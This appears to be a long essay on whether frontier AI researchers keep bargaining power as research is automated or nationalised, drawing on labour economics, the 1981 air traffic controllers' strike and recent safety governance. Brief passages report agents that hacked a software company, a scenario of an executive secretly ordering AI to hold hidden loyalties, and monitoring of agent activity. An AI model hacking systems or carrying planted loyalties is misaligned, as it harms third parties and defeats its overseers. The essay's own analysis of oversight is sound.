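Anthropic's total staff tripled in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. But a company study based on internal records and 17 interviews found that juniors had fallen from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires since early 2025, and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff. If the technical departments grew as fast as the rest of the company, they now have about twice as many juniors as before. In an April survey, around a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI.

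OpenAI shows signs of a similar change. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. The article predicts that human internships at OpenAI will be scarce.

These changes weaken beginners' bargaining position, but they could strengthen that of senior researchers for a while. Like Livermore's designers, AI researchers learn much of their judgement on the job. A company that hires fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced people to promote later. Senior staff will then take longer to replace, unless AI acquires that judgement first.

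AI also helps newcomers learn a laboratory's own systems, which shortens the delay. OpenAI reports that agents are very good at solving problems with its internal research infrastructure. Researchers now post fewer requests for help on one of its main technical support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' regular question hours, and one team stopped holding them. A recruit who replaced a departing expert could ask an agent many of the same questions. The answers would include some of the local knowledge that made ordinary German workers expensive to replace in the study of sudden deaths.

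Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the Anthropic study that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions that employees used to set up, direct and supervise AI systems rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. The waiting shows that the work depends on people's attention, but not on whose. Some of an agent's questions may need an expert, while others may need only someone authorized to give approval.

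### Training one's own substitute

Researchers may help replace themselves even when they are not trying to automate research. An employee who works through an AI system leaves a detailed record of what they asked, which results they trusted and when they changed direction. Anthropic used such records to find the 129 wrong turns in its test of judgement. A company could also use these records to train a model to make better choices.

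In their 2026 working paper "Labor as Capital", the economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li study how workers react to learning that companies can train AI on records of their behaviour. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes their experiment with 971 people from an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on such records, including the participants' own survey answers. The others watched a similar video that did not mention AI training. The economists then offered each participant $10 for permission to use their past answers. Of those who had learned about AI training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others.

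In the economists' model, a worker who shares knowledge helps the firm build a substitute, which later weakens the bargaining position of both the worker and their colleagues, because one person's recorded skill can partly replace another's. A worker who sells their records has no reason to count the harm to others. If one of two equally good experts sells, the firm has much less need to pay the other. The economists therefore favour letting staff bargain collectively over their work data, so that they can share the gains without undercutting one another.

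AI researchers are probably less likely to withhold anything than the people in the experiment. Many own stock in the company and want its models to improve, and a researcher who avoided the AI tools would fall behind colleagues who used them. Participants who withheld gave up only $10, while a researcher might give up a career. But the theoretical model helps explain how researchers could train their own substitutes even if they would all prefer to keep their leverage. Each person's records improve the AI model only slightly, while using it makes that person's work much easier now.

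### What automation may leave to people

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This is the most common reason to think that AI will not make researchers dispensable. But managers make many of these decisions, and they are the people staff would be trying to influence. If the last human tasks are choosing the company's goals and approving its products, executives may keep their power, but researchers will keep leverage only if executives cannot judge the work without them.

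Anthropic gives another reason for doubt. Major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If AI can do that routine work, a company might go years without needing the rare person who has a new idea. The hydrogen bomb took more than routine work, but Los Alamos could do without Teller once it had his idea.

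People may also have to answer for what the AI does. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious to human reviewers. Those reviewers could refuse to vouch for a system, as a weapons laboratory director could for a warhead. They would have leverage only if the company needed their approval and could not appoint someone more agreeable. Reviewing 50 cases a week takes very few people, so management could choose them carefully.

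Staff who work on a model know things about its training that outsiders don't, and they can reveal what they know even if the company no longer needs their labour. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive who has replaced the staff with AI secretly orders the AI to make its successors loyal to the executive. As long as people still work on the training, one of them might notice and tell someone. This influence could outlast the power to delay research, because one witness may be enough. But a company can limit who sees sensitive work, and automation makes that easier. A witness's information also becomes outdated as new models replace old ones.

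The AI itself may refuse some orders if its developers have trained it to. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, and that systems doing AI research refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around security. In one respect, such refusals could be more dependable than a protest by staff, who have to find one another and agree to act. A company may run thousands of copies of a model with the same training, and if that training works, nearly all of them will refuse.

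But the company decides which orders its AI will refuse, and can train a new version without the restriction. Forethought therefore also recommends outside audits, published rules for how models should behave, and security that even senior executives cannot override. AI that refused illegal orders would not protect against harmful but legal ones, such as orders to work on a military contract that many employees oppose. It also would not give employees a new way to make demands. They could still use their present leverage to help decide what later models will refuse, and that influence might last after the company no longer needs them.

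### How to tell whether leverage is falling

Lovely's claim that AI staff are near the peak of their power is plausible, but the timing may differ with seniority. Junior researchers may already be past their peak, because they face more competition from AI than they did in 2024. The few people who can direct a large research programme may still be gaining leverage, because AI has made each month of their work more valuable and cannot yet replace their judgement.

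OpenAI's record of human intervention is a more useful measure of whether researchers are becoming dispensable than headcount or the amount of AI-written code. A company can hire thousands of salespeople and engineers while it becomes less dependent on its researchers, and people might still have to choose what to build with AI-written code. If the share of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that needed human help fell from over half to almost none, and the agents also took over high-level planning, the company would depend much less on people's work. Anthropic's agents spend 80 percent of session time waiting, and a fall in that share would also suggest less dependence on people, unless the company had hired more of them to answer the agents.

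The departure of an entire senior team would be a more direct test. METR could compare how fast a laboratory's unreleased models improved before and after the team left, using internal data like those it saw at Anthropic. If progress continued at the same rate without equally experienced replacements, that would show the replacement delay had become short. The comparison would have to allow for changes in computing and for work the team had already finished, which could keep scores rising for months.

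Even that test would measure only how much a company loses when staff leave. To see whether researchers had less say over how their work is used, one would need to compare two similar demands, made before and after a company automated more of its research, by groups equally important to the work and equally ready to leave. Suppose a company gave up a $500 million contract in 2026 to keep twenty leading researchers, then in 2028 let a similar group leave rather than give up a contract of the same value. If nothing else had made the later contract harder to give up, automation would be the most likely reason.

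## If the state becomes the only employer of frontier AI researchers

Automation weakens researchers' bargaining power by making it quicker to do without them. A government could weaken it as much without replacing anyone, by leaving researchers nowhere else to do the same work. Some people want the American government to merge the leading AI laboratories into one national project, or to own them. Researchers would then have a single employer, as Soviet weapons scientists did, and could no longer leave one company for another.

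### Why a single buyer can pay less

An employer that competes with many others can hire one more person at the going rate. A single employer has to make a better offer to attract each further recruit, because the people willing to accept less have already joined. If everyone in the same job gets the same pay, raising the offer for a newcomer means raising pay for everyone else too.

Suppose a project pays 100 researchers $500,000 each and must raise everyone's pay by 1 percent, to $505,000, to attract one more. Hiring that person costs $505,000 in salary plus $5,000 raises for the other 100, or about $1 million. The project will stop hiring once another researcher would add less than that in value, and it will then be paying each researcher about half of what an extra one is worth to it.

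Economists call the value that one more worker adds the *marginal revenue product*. Let *e* be the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. One more worker then costs the employer the wage times (1 + 1/*e*). The employer hires until that cost equals the marginal revenue product, which gives

wage = marginal revenue product × *e* / (1 + *e*).

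In the example, *e* is 1, so staff get 50 percent of the product. If *e* were 4, they would get 80 percent. When many employers compete, *e* is very large for each of them and pay approaches the full product.

Leading AI researchers negotiate their pay individually, so the formula fits them less well than it fits people on a common pay scale. A single employer that can make each person a separate offer doesn't have to raise everyone's pay. It can push each person's pay down towards the least they would accept, which depends on their outside option.

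The same reasoning applies to other things that staff value, such as a right to refuse certain work. If researchers would give up 5 percent of their pay to have this right, withdrawing it without compensation is equivalent to a 5 percent pay cut. The project would lose about 20 percent of its staff if *e* is 4, but only about 5 percent if *e* is 1. A single employer could instead keep the right and pay 5 percent less, which would be the better option if staff seldom used it. The state would have most reason to withdraw the right when many people were about to use it.

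Economists have estimated *e* for public employers of nurses and teachers, who often have only a few workplaces within reach. *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs, 2010) studies Veterans Affairs hospitals after a change in American law replaced their national pay scale for nurses with local ones. In the short run, a 10 percent raise brought a hospital only about 1 percent more nurses, so *e* was about 0.1. In Norway, schools with many unfilled posts paid teachers a premium of about 10 percent. *The Elasticity of Labor Supply at the Establishment Level* (Falch, 2010) uses the premium's effect on staffing to estimate an *e* of about 1.4. *Estimating the Firm's Labor Supply Curve in a "New Monopsony" Framework* (Ransom and Sims, 2010) estimates an *e* of about 3.7 from how salaries affected Missouri teachers' decisions to quit.

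In the formula, these figures imply pay of 9, 58 and 79 percent of what the worker adds. The lowest figure is too low to take literally, because nurses need time to move or change jobs and a short-run estimate therefore exaggerates the employer's power. The formula shows how far an employer could hold pay down, but these employers actually paid according to official scales. The wide range makes it hard to guess a number for AI researchers. A national project would leave them fewer alternatives at home than the teachers had, but many more employers abroad would want them.

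### Where else could a researcher go?

In the earlier invented example of a walkout, the staff had a 0.5 chance of leaving and the employer's expected loss was $600 million. If leaving means giving up frontier research, that chance might fall to 0.1. The expected loss would then be 0.1 × 6 × $200 million = $120 million, even though replacing the staff would still take six months. An employer that would have made a $500 million concession could now refuse. A race could restore the original loss only if it raised the value of each month from $200 million to $1 billion.

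A state project could close off researchers' alternatives in several ways:

- Security clearances. After a dispute, the state can refuse a person clearance for work at contractors and other agencies as well as at the project.
- Secrecy duties. These continue after a person resigns and make the researcher less useful to a new employer.
- Limits on foreign work. American nuclear specialists already need specific permission to help the civil nuclear programmes of some countries, including China. A similar rule for AI could cover laboratories in allied countries too.
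- Control of computing power. The state could own the largest data centres or license their use.

A government could impose all of these restrictions on private companies without merging them. Researchers could then move between companies, but only to those the government had approved. The state would also lose some staff because of the restrictions. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and a project that couldn't give them security clearances would have fewer people to replace anyone who left.

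### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

The United States government once suddenly lost most of its specialists in an essential job, air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employed nearly all the country's civilian controllers, so those who fell out with it had few other places to work in their field. In 1981 their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), demanded a raise of $10,000 a year, a 32-hour week and full retirement benefits after 20 years. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz's *More Than a Labor Dispute* reports that these demands would have cost an estimated $770 million, while the government offered $40 million. According to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*, the union claimed in the final talks to have cut its demands to about $500 million, but the FAA calculated their cost at $681 million.

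The controllers walked out on August 3. Federal employees may not legally strike, and President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. On August 5 he dismissed those who had stayed out. Butterworth and colleagues count 11,350 dismissals. The FAA's own history, *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998), reports 10,438 strikers and 4,669 remaining working controllers. The government fined PATCO, stripped it of its right to represent controllers, and barred the strikers from FAA jobs until August 1993, when President Clinton lifted the ban. Over 5,000 former controllers applied within about six weeks that autumn.

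#### Who kept the aircraft flying

The FAA had started preparing more than a year before the strike. About 3,000 supervisors and 900 military controllers joined some 2,000 controllers who had not struck, and many of them worked 60-hour weeks. The agency also reduced the workload by telling each airline at a major airport what share of its flights to drop in each hour, a plan described in Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*. At O'Hare in Chicago, the largest cut was 60 percent, between 7 and 8 in the evening. The airlines chose which flights to cancel and tended to pick the least profitable.

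These measures worked better than the strikers had expected. In August and September, investigators found that the system could handle 75 to 83 percent of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike (NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*). The NTSB also reported that by September 1 the Denver tower had on some days handled about 94 percent of its former traffic with 60 percent of its former controllers. Before the strike, the FAA had believed that it employed more controllers than it needed, which helps explain how the remaining controllers could cope.

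#### How long replacement took

Air traffic recovered much sooner than the controller workforce. McLure (1986), in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*, told Congress that the special restrictions initially cut traffic by about 20 percent, and that the FAA lifted the last of them in December 1983, 28 months after the strike. But the number of fully qualified controllers had fallen from 13,200 to about 3,400, and by September 1985 it had risen to only about 8,300.

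The FAA found applicants easily, receiving more than 45,000 applications in the first four weeks and giving its aptitude test over 400,000 times by 1992. It sent about 25,000 of the people tested to its academy, where about 40 percent failed or withdrew. Before the strike, controllers had needed four to five years to qualify fully. The government roughly halved that time by waiving rules on how long people had to serve in each grade, but the FAA did not consider the recovery complete until mid-1992, almost 11 years after the strike.

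The controllers who stayed carried much of the burden. At six facilities around New York, McLure found 44 percent fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike, although traffic had grown by over 18 percent. At five of these facilities, 77 percent of the radar controllers surveyed said they had to handle too much traffic at peak times. Most of the controllers, supervisors and managers surveyed still rated the system's overall safety as adequate or better. In June 1986, GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing Issues* (1986) reported that the FAA was unlikely to meet its staffing goals for that year or the next. Congress was considering a bill to rehire some of the strikers, which could have helped the FAA reach those goals sooner, but the remaining workforce opposed taking them back, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986).

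#### Why the government did not concede

The government accepted years of disruption to avoid meeting the union's demands. In 1981 air transport was a $30 billion-a-year business, so a 20 percent cut in traffic might have cost it up to $500 million a month in revenue. At that rate, it would have lost more in less than two months than the difference between the union's last package and the government's offer. The real loss was probably smaller, because the airlines dropped their weakest flights and the FAA relaxed the limits over time.

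But most of this loss fell on airlines and passengers, while the government would have had to pay for a settlement. The FAA did not depend on ticket sales, so *V* was smaller for it than for the airlines. Conceding would also have cost more than the union's package, because both sides knew that other federal employees would ask for similar terms. Reagan later wrote that "no president could tolerate an illegal strike by Federal employees", which suggests that he would have refused even a cheaper demand if it was backed by an illegal strike.

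The strike also complicates the prediction that people with nowhere else to go won't leave. About 85 percent of PATCO's members walked out, though they had few other places to do the same work. Many thought they could not lose their jobs. One striker recalled, "I thought Reagan was bluffing." Union leaders had reportedly claimed that the president would support them in private. The head of what remained of PATCO said in AIN's *Control issues 25 years after Patco strike* (2006) that nobody had expected the dismissals. At later hearings in Atlanta, most strikers apologised and asked for their jobs back. The lack of other employers didn't prevent the walkout, but it made the consequences much worse for those who had misjudged the government.

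Staff on a national AI project could have more bargaining power than air traffic controllers did. The FAA could limit flights, but a government in a scientific race with another country can't limit its research without losing ground. The FAA's supervisors could also do the controllers' work, whereas the managers of a research project may not be able to do the research. However, a government that refused PATCO's demands for more money and shorter hours seems even less likely to give up a military use of AI because its staff object, especially if it fears a foreign rival.

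### Why researchers might keep some power

People who left a national project could still earn a good living writing ordinary software, working in finance or teaching, and some already have enough money not to work. If these alternatives raised the chance of a walkout from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected loss in the example would be $360 million. That could win a raise or an independent safety review, but not the $500 million concession. How far the chance recovers depends on what researchers would miss if they left. For someone who mainly wants to work at the frontier of AI, a high salary at a bank would make up for little of the loss.

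Public pay scales might also leave the project short of staff, since civil service pay could not come close to what companies offer leading researchers. A sole employer also hires fewer people than competing employers would, because it has to raise everyone's pay to attract each additional recruit. A thinly staffed project would take longer to recover from a departure. But the controllers did not get their old jobs back despite a long shortage, and the government could avoid its own pay rules by using a contractor, as it does at the nuclear weapons laboratories. That might help contractor staff, since the legal ban on strikes by federal employees generally would not apply to them.

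A single employer can also make joint action easier. In a national project, staff who refused work would not have to persuade people at other companies to refuse it too, because no other domestic laboratory could take it over. They would also share managers and many of the same complaints. Air traffic controllers had that kind of unity, and they formed a new union within a few years of PATCO's defeat. If AI researchers organised well enough to restore a 50% chance of leaving, and their joint departure delayed the work by 12 months instead of six, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 12 × $200 million = $1.2 billion, twice the original figure. But secrecy would make it harder for them to organise, because managers can divide a secret project into groups that are forbidden to discuss their work with each other.

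Some competition for staff might also survive, since several agencies could run their own AI programmes, or contractors could bid against each other for researchers. A government could forbid such bidding, as the AEC did with Livermore, but foreign laboratories would be harder to control. Researchers could use an offer from an allied country to bargain at home unless the government stopped them from accepting it.

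### One project or several

The case for a national project mostly concerns safety and security rather than labour. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the arguments for and against centralising work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Forethought thinks centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but stresses that this is an uncertain guess.

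A single Western project would remove companies' incentive to neglect safety so they can release a model before a competitor. Regulation could achieve some of this without a merger, and teams inside the project might still race each other. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, because they examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

A single state project could increase or reduce the American lead over China. Pooling computing power might increase it, allowing the United States to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond with a merged project of its own, and bureaucracy or a loss of innovation could erase the American advantage. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause while ahead.

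Security is a better argument for merging. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and access to the government's best protection against spies. But it would also be a more attractive target, and a very large one might have more staff and buildings for a spy to exploit than several smaller laboratories combined. Forethought thinks the government could protect several projects or set strict rules for them, though it admits its writers are not security specialists.

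Its main objection is that one project would concentrate power. Rivals with the expertise to notice wrongdoing would disappear, and so would the commercial pressure to sell the best systems widely. The project would also work more closely with the president's administration, which could make it easier for a small group to seize control with AI's help. Legal checks could reduce the danger, but a government can repeal them more easily than a company can abolish its competitors. The bargaining argument adds to this worry. A researcher at a private laboratory who discovers a secret plan can refuse to take part and join another company. In a single project, refusing would mean giving up frontier work, and no rival laboratory would have experts to judge the researcher's accusation.

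How a project is designed could matter more than whether there is one or several. Forethought suggests a central project that only does the initial training and safety tests, then shares nearly state-of-the-art models with companies that adapt and sell them. Researchers who adapt models could still choose among several employers, but those who do the initial training would have only one. Another suggestion is to keep several projects and require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. The government would then control training, and researchers could still change employers.

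Forethought also rejects the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising training costs may reduce the number of laboratories, but if revenue is more than double the cost, a second project can still pay for itself. Antitrust law discourages monopoly, and governments can get involved through contracts. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as closer to work in progress, examines joint development by several governments. An international project might reduce the fear that a rival country will go ahead, but it could also close off the foreign jobs that researchers in a national project might have used to bargain.

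AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies reach the frontier. Researchers would have many employers instead of one. But anyone could study their methods, which would make them easier to replace, so they might gain less leverage than the number of employers suggests.

### How far governments had gone by December 2026

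By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had merged its frontier laboratories into a national project. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI still hired separately, and several Chinese companies were developing competing models.

In autumn 2026 Sam Altman described three possible outcomes for AI to OpenAI's staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He reportedly preferred the first, an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, would merge the main laboratories or put their research under one international organisation. In the third, which he called terrible, a single company's self-improving AI would give it enough economic power to deprive its rivals of computing resources. This third outcome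 would also leave researchers with one employer, though it would be a company rather than a state.

In the debate over state ownership, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objected to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), responded to similar demands that summer by noting that every major technological revolution eventually prompts calls for far-reaching political control.

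The companies mostly asked for regulation. On November 30 Dario Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block the training or release of models, and requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reported that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. It also quoted David Sacks, a White House adviser, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its costs more easily than start-ups. A power to block training would let the state stop a project, but the companies would remain separate employers.

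Contracts had gone further than legislation. The Pentagon's deals with seven companies for classified use made the government an important customer, but they did not make it the researchers' employer or stop the companies from hiring one another's staff.

The American government also put pressure on companies it did not own. Besides designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, it restricted exports of the company's technology in June because of possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and Anthropic temporarily closed access to the model, according to Inc. Russia. According to a headline in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, the Pentagon's Emil Michael vowed to impose export controls if laboratories did not cooperate with the government. A White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted a charter that autumn and began setting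 up rules for reporting hacks and rogue models. Government testing of new models before release was still voluntary.

In June President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and says that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. By December there was no public sign that the government had acquired such a stake. Even if it had acquired one, researchers at a partly state-owned company could still have resigned and joined a competitor, unless the government owned enough of every company to stop them from hiring each other's researchers.

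## Proposals to write staff influence into contracts and law

Researchers who expect AI or a single state employer to weaken their bargaining position could use their current leverage to obtain lasting rules. The union members at Google DeepMind, for example, are asking for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects. Other proposals would protect whistleblowers, give employees board seats, or place outside evaluators inside laboratories.

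A rule that staff win by threatening to leave has to hold after the threat has gone. An employer will follow the rule as long as it would lose more by breaking it than by following it. While staff are scarce, they can cause that loss themselves, because an employer that breaks the rule risks losing *p* × *d* × *V*. Once successors or AI have brought *d* close to zero, something else has to cause the loss, such as a court, a regulator or bad publicity.

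Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. At a maximum of $365 million a year, a company would obey a rule that cost it $200 million a year, but it might pay the fine rather than give up business worth $2 billion a year.

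| Instrument | Who can revoke it | Who enforces it | If the company no longer needs its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual right to refuse projects | The employer, at least for new recruits | The employee, in court | It protects the individual but has no effect on the project |
| Ethics body with a veto | Whoever controls the company, unless an outsider can hold it to the promise | The body itself, if it can go to court | It can still work if its members and budget are independent |
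| Elected staff directors | Shareholders, or the legislature if the law requires the seats | The directors, by voting | The seats may remain, but fewer people elect them |
| Whistleblower law | The legislature | The employee, through a legal claim | It protects the few remaining witnesses |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, unless the law requires them | The evaluators, by publishing | They can continue, because they are not staff |

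### A right to refuse projects

Under a refusal clause, an employee who objects to a project can ask for other work, and the employer may not dismiss or demote them for asking. Since 1967, doctors and nurses in Britain have had a similar legal right to refuse to take part in most abortions, and the health service has to find someone else when they refuse.

Such a clause makes refusing less risky, so more people may do it. Suppose a project needs 30 of a company's 40 specialists. If refusing could lose them their jobs, perhaps two refuse and the project goes ahead. If their jobs are safe, 12 might refuse, which leaves the company two people short. It would then have to recruit, drop the project or give some of the work to AI. If AI could do that work, the company would lose almost nothing by honouring the clause.

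A clause letting staff refuse assignments would also suit bomb designers better than people who train general-purpose models. The same model can write software for a bank and analyse intelligence for the Pentagon, so someone who works on Gemini cannot decline only the military part. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes a campaign to stop Google selling cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people that January. The clause would have helped little, because the employee objected to what Google sold and to whom. Few employers would agree to a clause broad enough to cover such cases, because it would let people stop working on the company's main product while keeping their salaries.

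### DeepMind's ethics board

The promises DeepMind's founders obtained from Google in 2014 were unusually strong because they were conditions of the sale. Besides the ban on military use, the agreement put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under the ethics board, according to Lovely. The board's members included Google's co-founder Larry Page and Toby Ord, who later wrote *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

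DeepMind refused to say who was on the board. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about it several times and got one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Demis Hassabis said the board had convened and was "progressing very well". By Lovely's account, the board had already held its only meeting. Outsiders who did not know its members could hardly notice that it had stopped meeting.

DeepMind's managers kept seeking a firmer arrangement and proposed a partial spin-off, among other options, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, Hassabis denied that he had compromised to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence. He pointed to "much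 bigger geopolitical uncertainties" and said that AI companies needed to work with governments.

Outsiders don't have the text of the 2014 clauses, so they cannot tell whether Google broke them. The founders were best placed to enforce the clauses, but they had become senior employees of the company they would have had to sue. At least one founder also came to accept military work. Staff who had joined because of the promises were not parties to the sale.

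An ethics body would be more likely to work if the company could not dismiss its members, cut its budget or withhold information from it, and if someone outside the company could go to court when the company ignored it. OpenAI has made promises that outsiders can enforce. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before they let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, in decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general can enforce this requirement even if OpenAI employs few researchers. But they have to learn of a breach first, and the agreement gives staff no veto.

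### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known safety promises in a policy that it could rewrite. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and later included a commitment to pause development if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026 without needing any outside body's approval. Employees who had joined partly because of the commitment probably had no legal claim.

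An earlier change attracted less notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning tests included in the original promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

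A company has some good reasons to want this freedom. It learns more about the risks as it goes along, and it may think that pausing alone would only put a less careful rival in front. A race raises *C*, the cost of keeping the promise, so a promise by a single company is most likely to fail when the race is closest. A law that made every company pause under the same conditions would lower *C* for each of them.

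### Seats on the board

Staff could also elect some of a company's directors. One or two directors on a board of nine could not block a contract, but they would learn about it before the company signed. In Germany, companies with more than 2,000 employees must give staff half the seats on the supervisory board, although shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

The share of seats staff get under this system depends on the size of the workforce. A German company that used AI to shrink below 2,000 employees would have to give staff only a third of the seats, and at 500 or fewer it would generally not have to give them any. Even if staff kept their seats, the company would decide which employees stayed and could therefore vote.

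A scientist on the board does not necessarily represent the staff. In 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, used his seat to help dismiss Sam Altman, a decision that almost all his colleagues opposed.

### Protection for people who speak out

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people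 who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

California has since passed a law, SB 53, that protects some warnings of catastrophic danger, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would protect reports made inside the company as well as outside it, and ban contract terms that force disputes into private arbitration. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), former employees and contractors could also use it, and would have six years to bring a claim. The bill offers no reward, unlike the American programme for reporting securities fraud.

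In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5. Democrats had just won majorities in both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so supporters may have to start again.

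Even with a law, employees may struggle to prove why they lost their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face that summer. He says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason, although talking to METR was his job. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns". A whistleblower law could let a court examine both accounts, but the researchers would still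 have to show that their warnings had led to the dismissals, and perhaps that the law covered conversations with a nonprofit evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On September 12 Altman had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to bring in *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic joined Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia in signing a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules for dealing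 with the companies they assess.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its pledge. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and laboratories told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks, so even narrow redactions can matter.

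According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work directly. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties.

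OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers called the agreements a retreat, while OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

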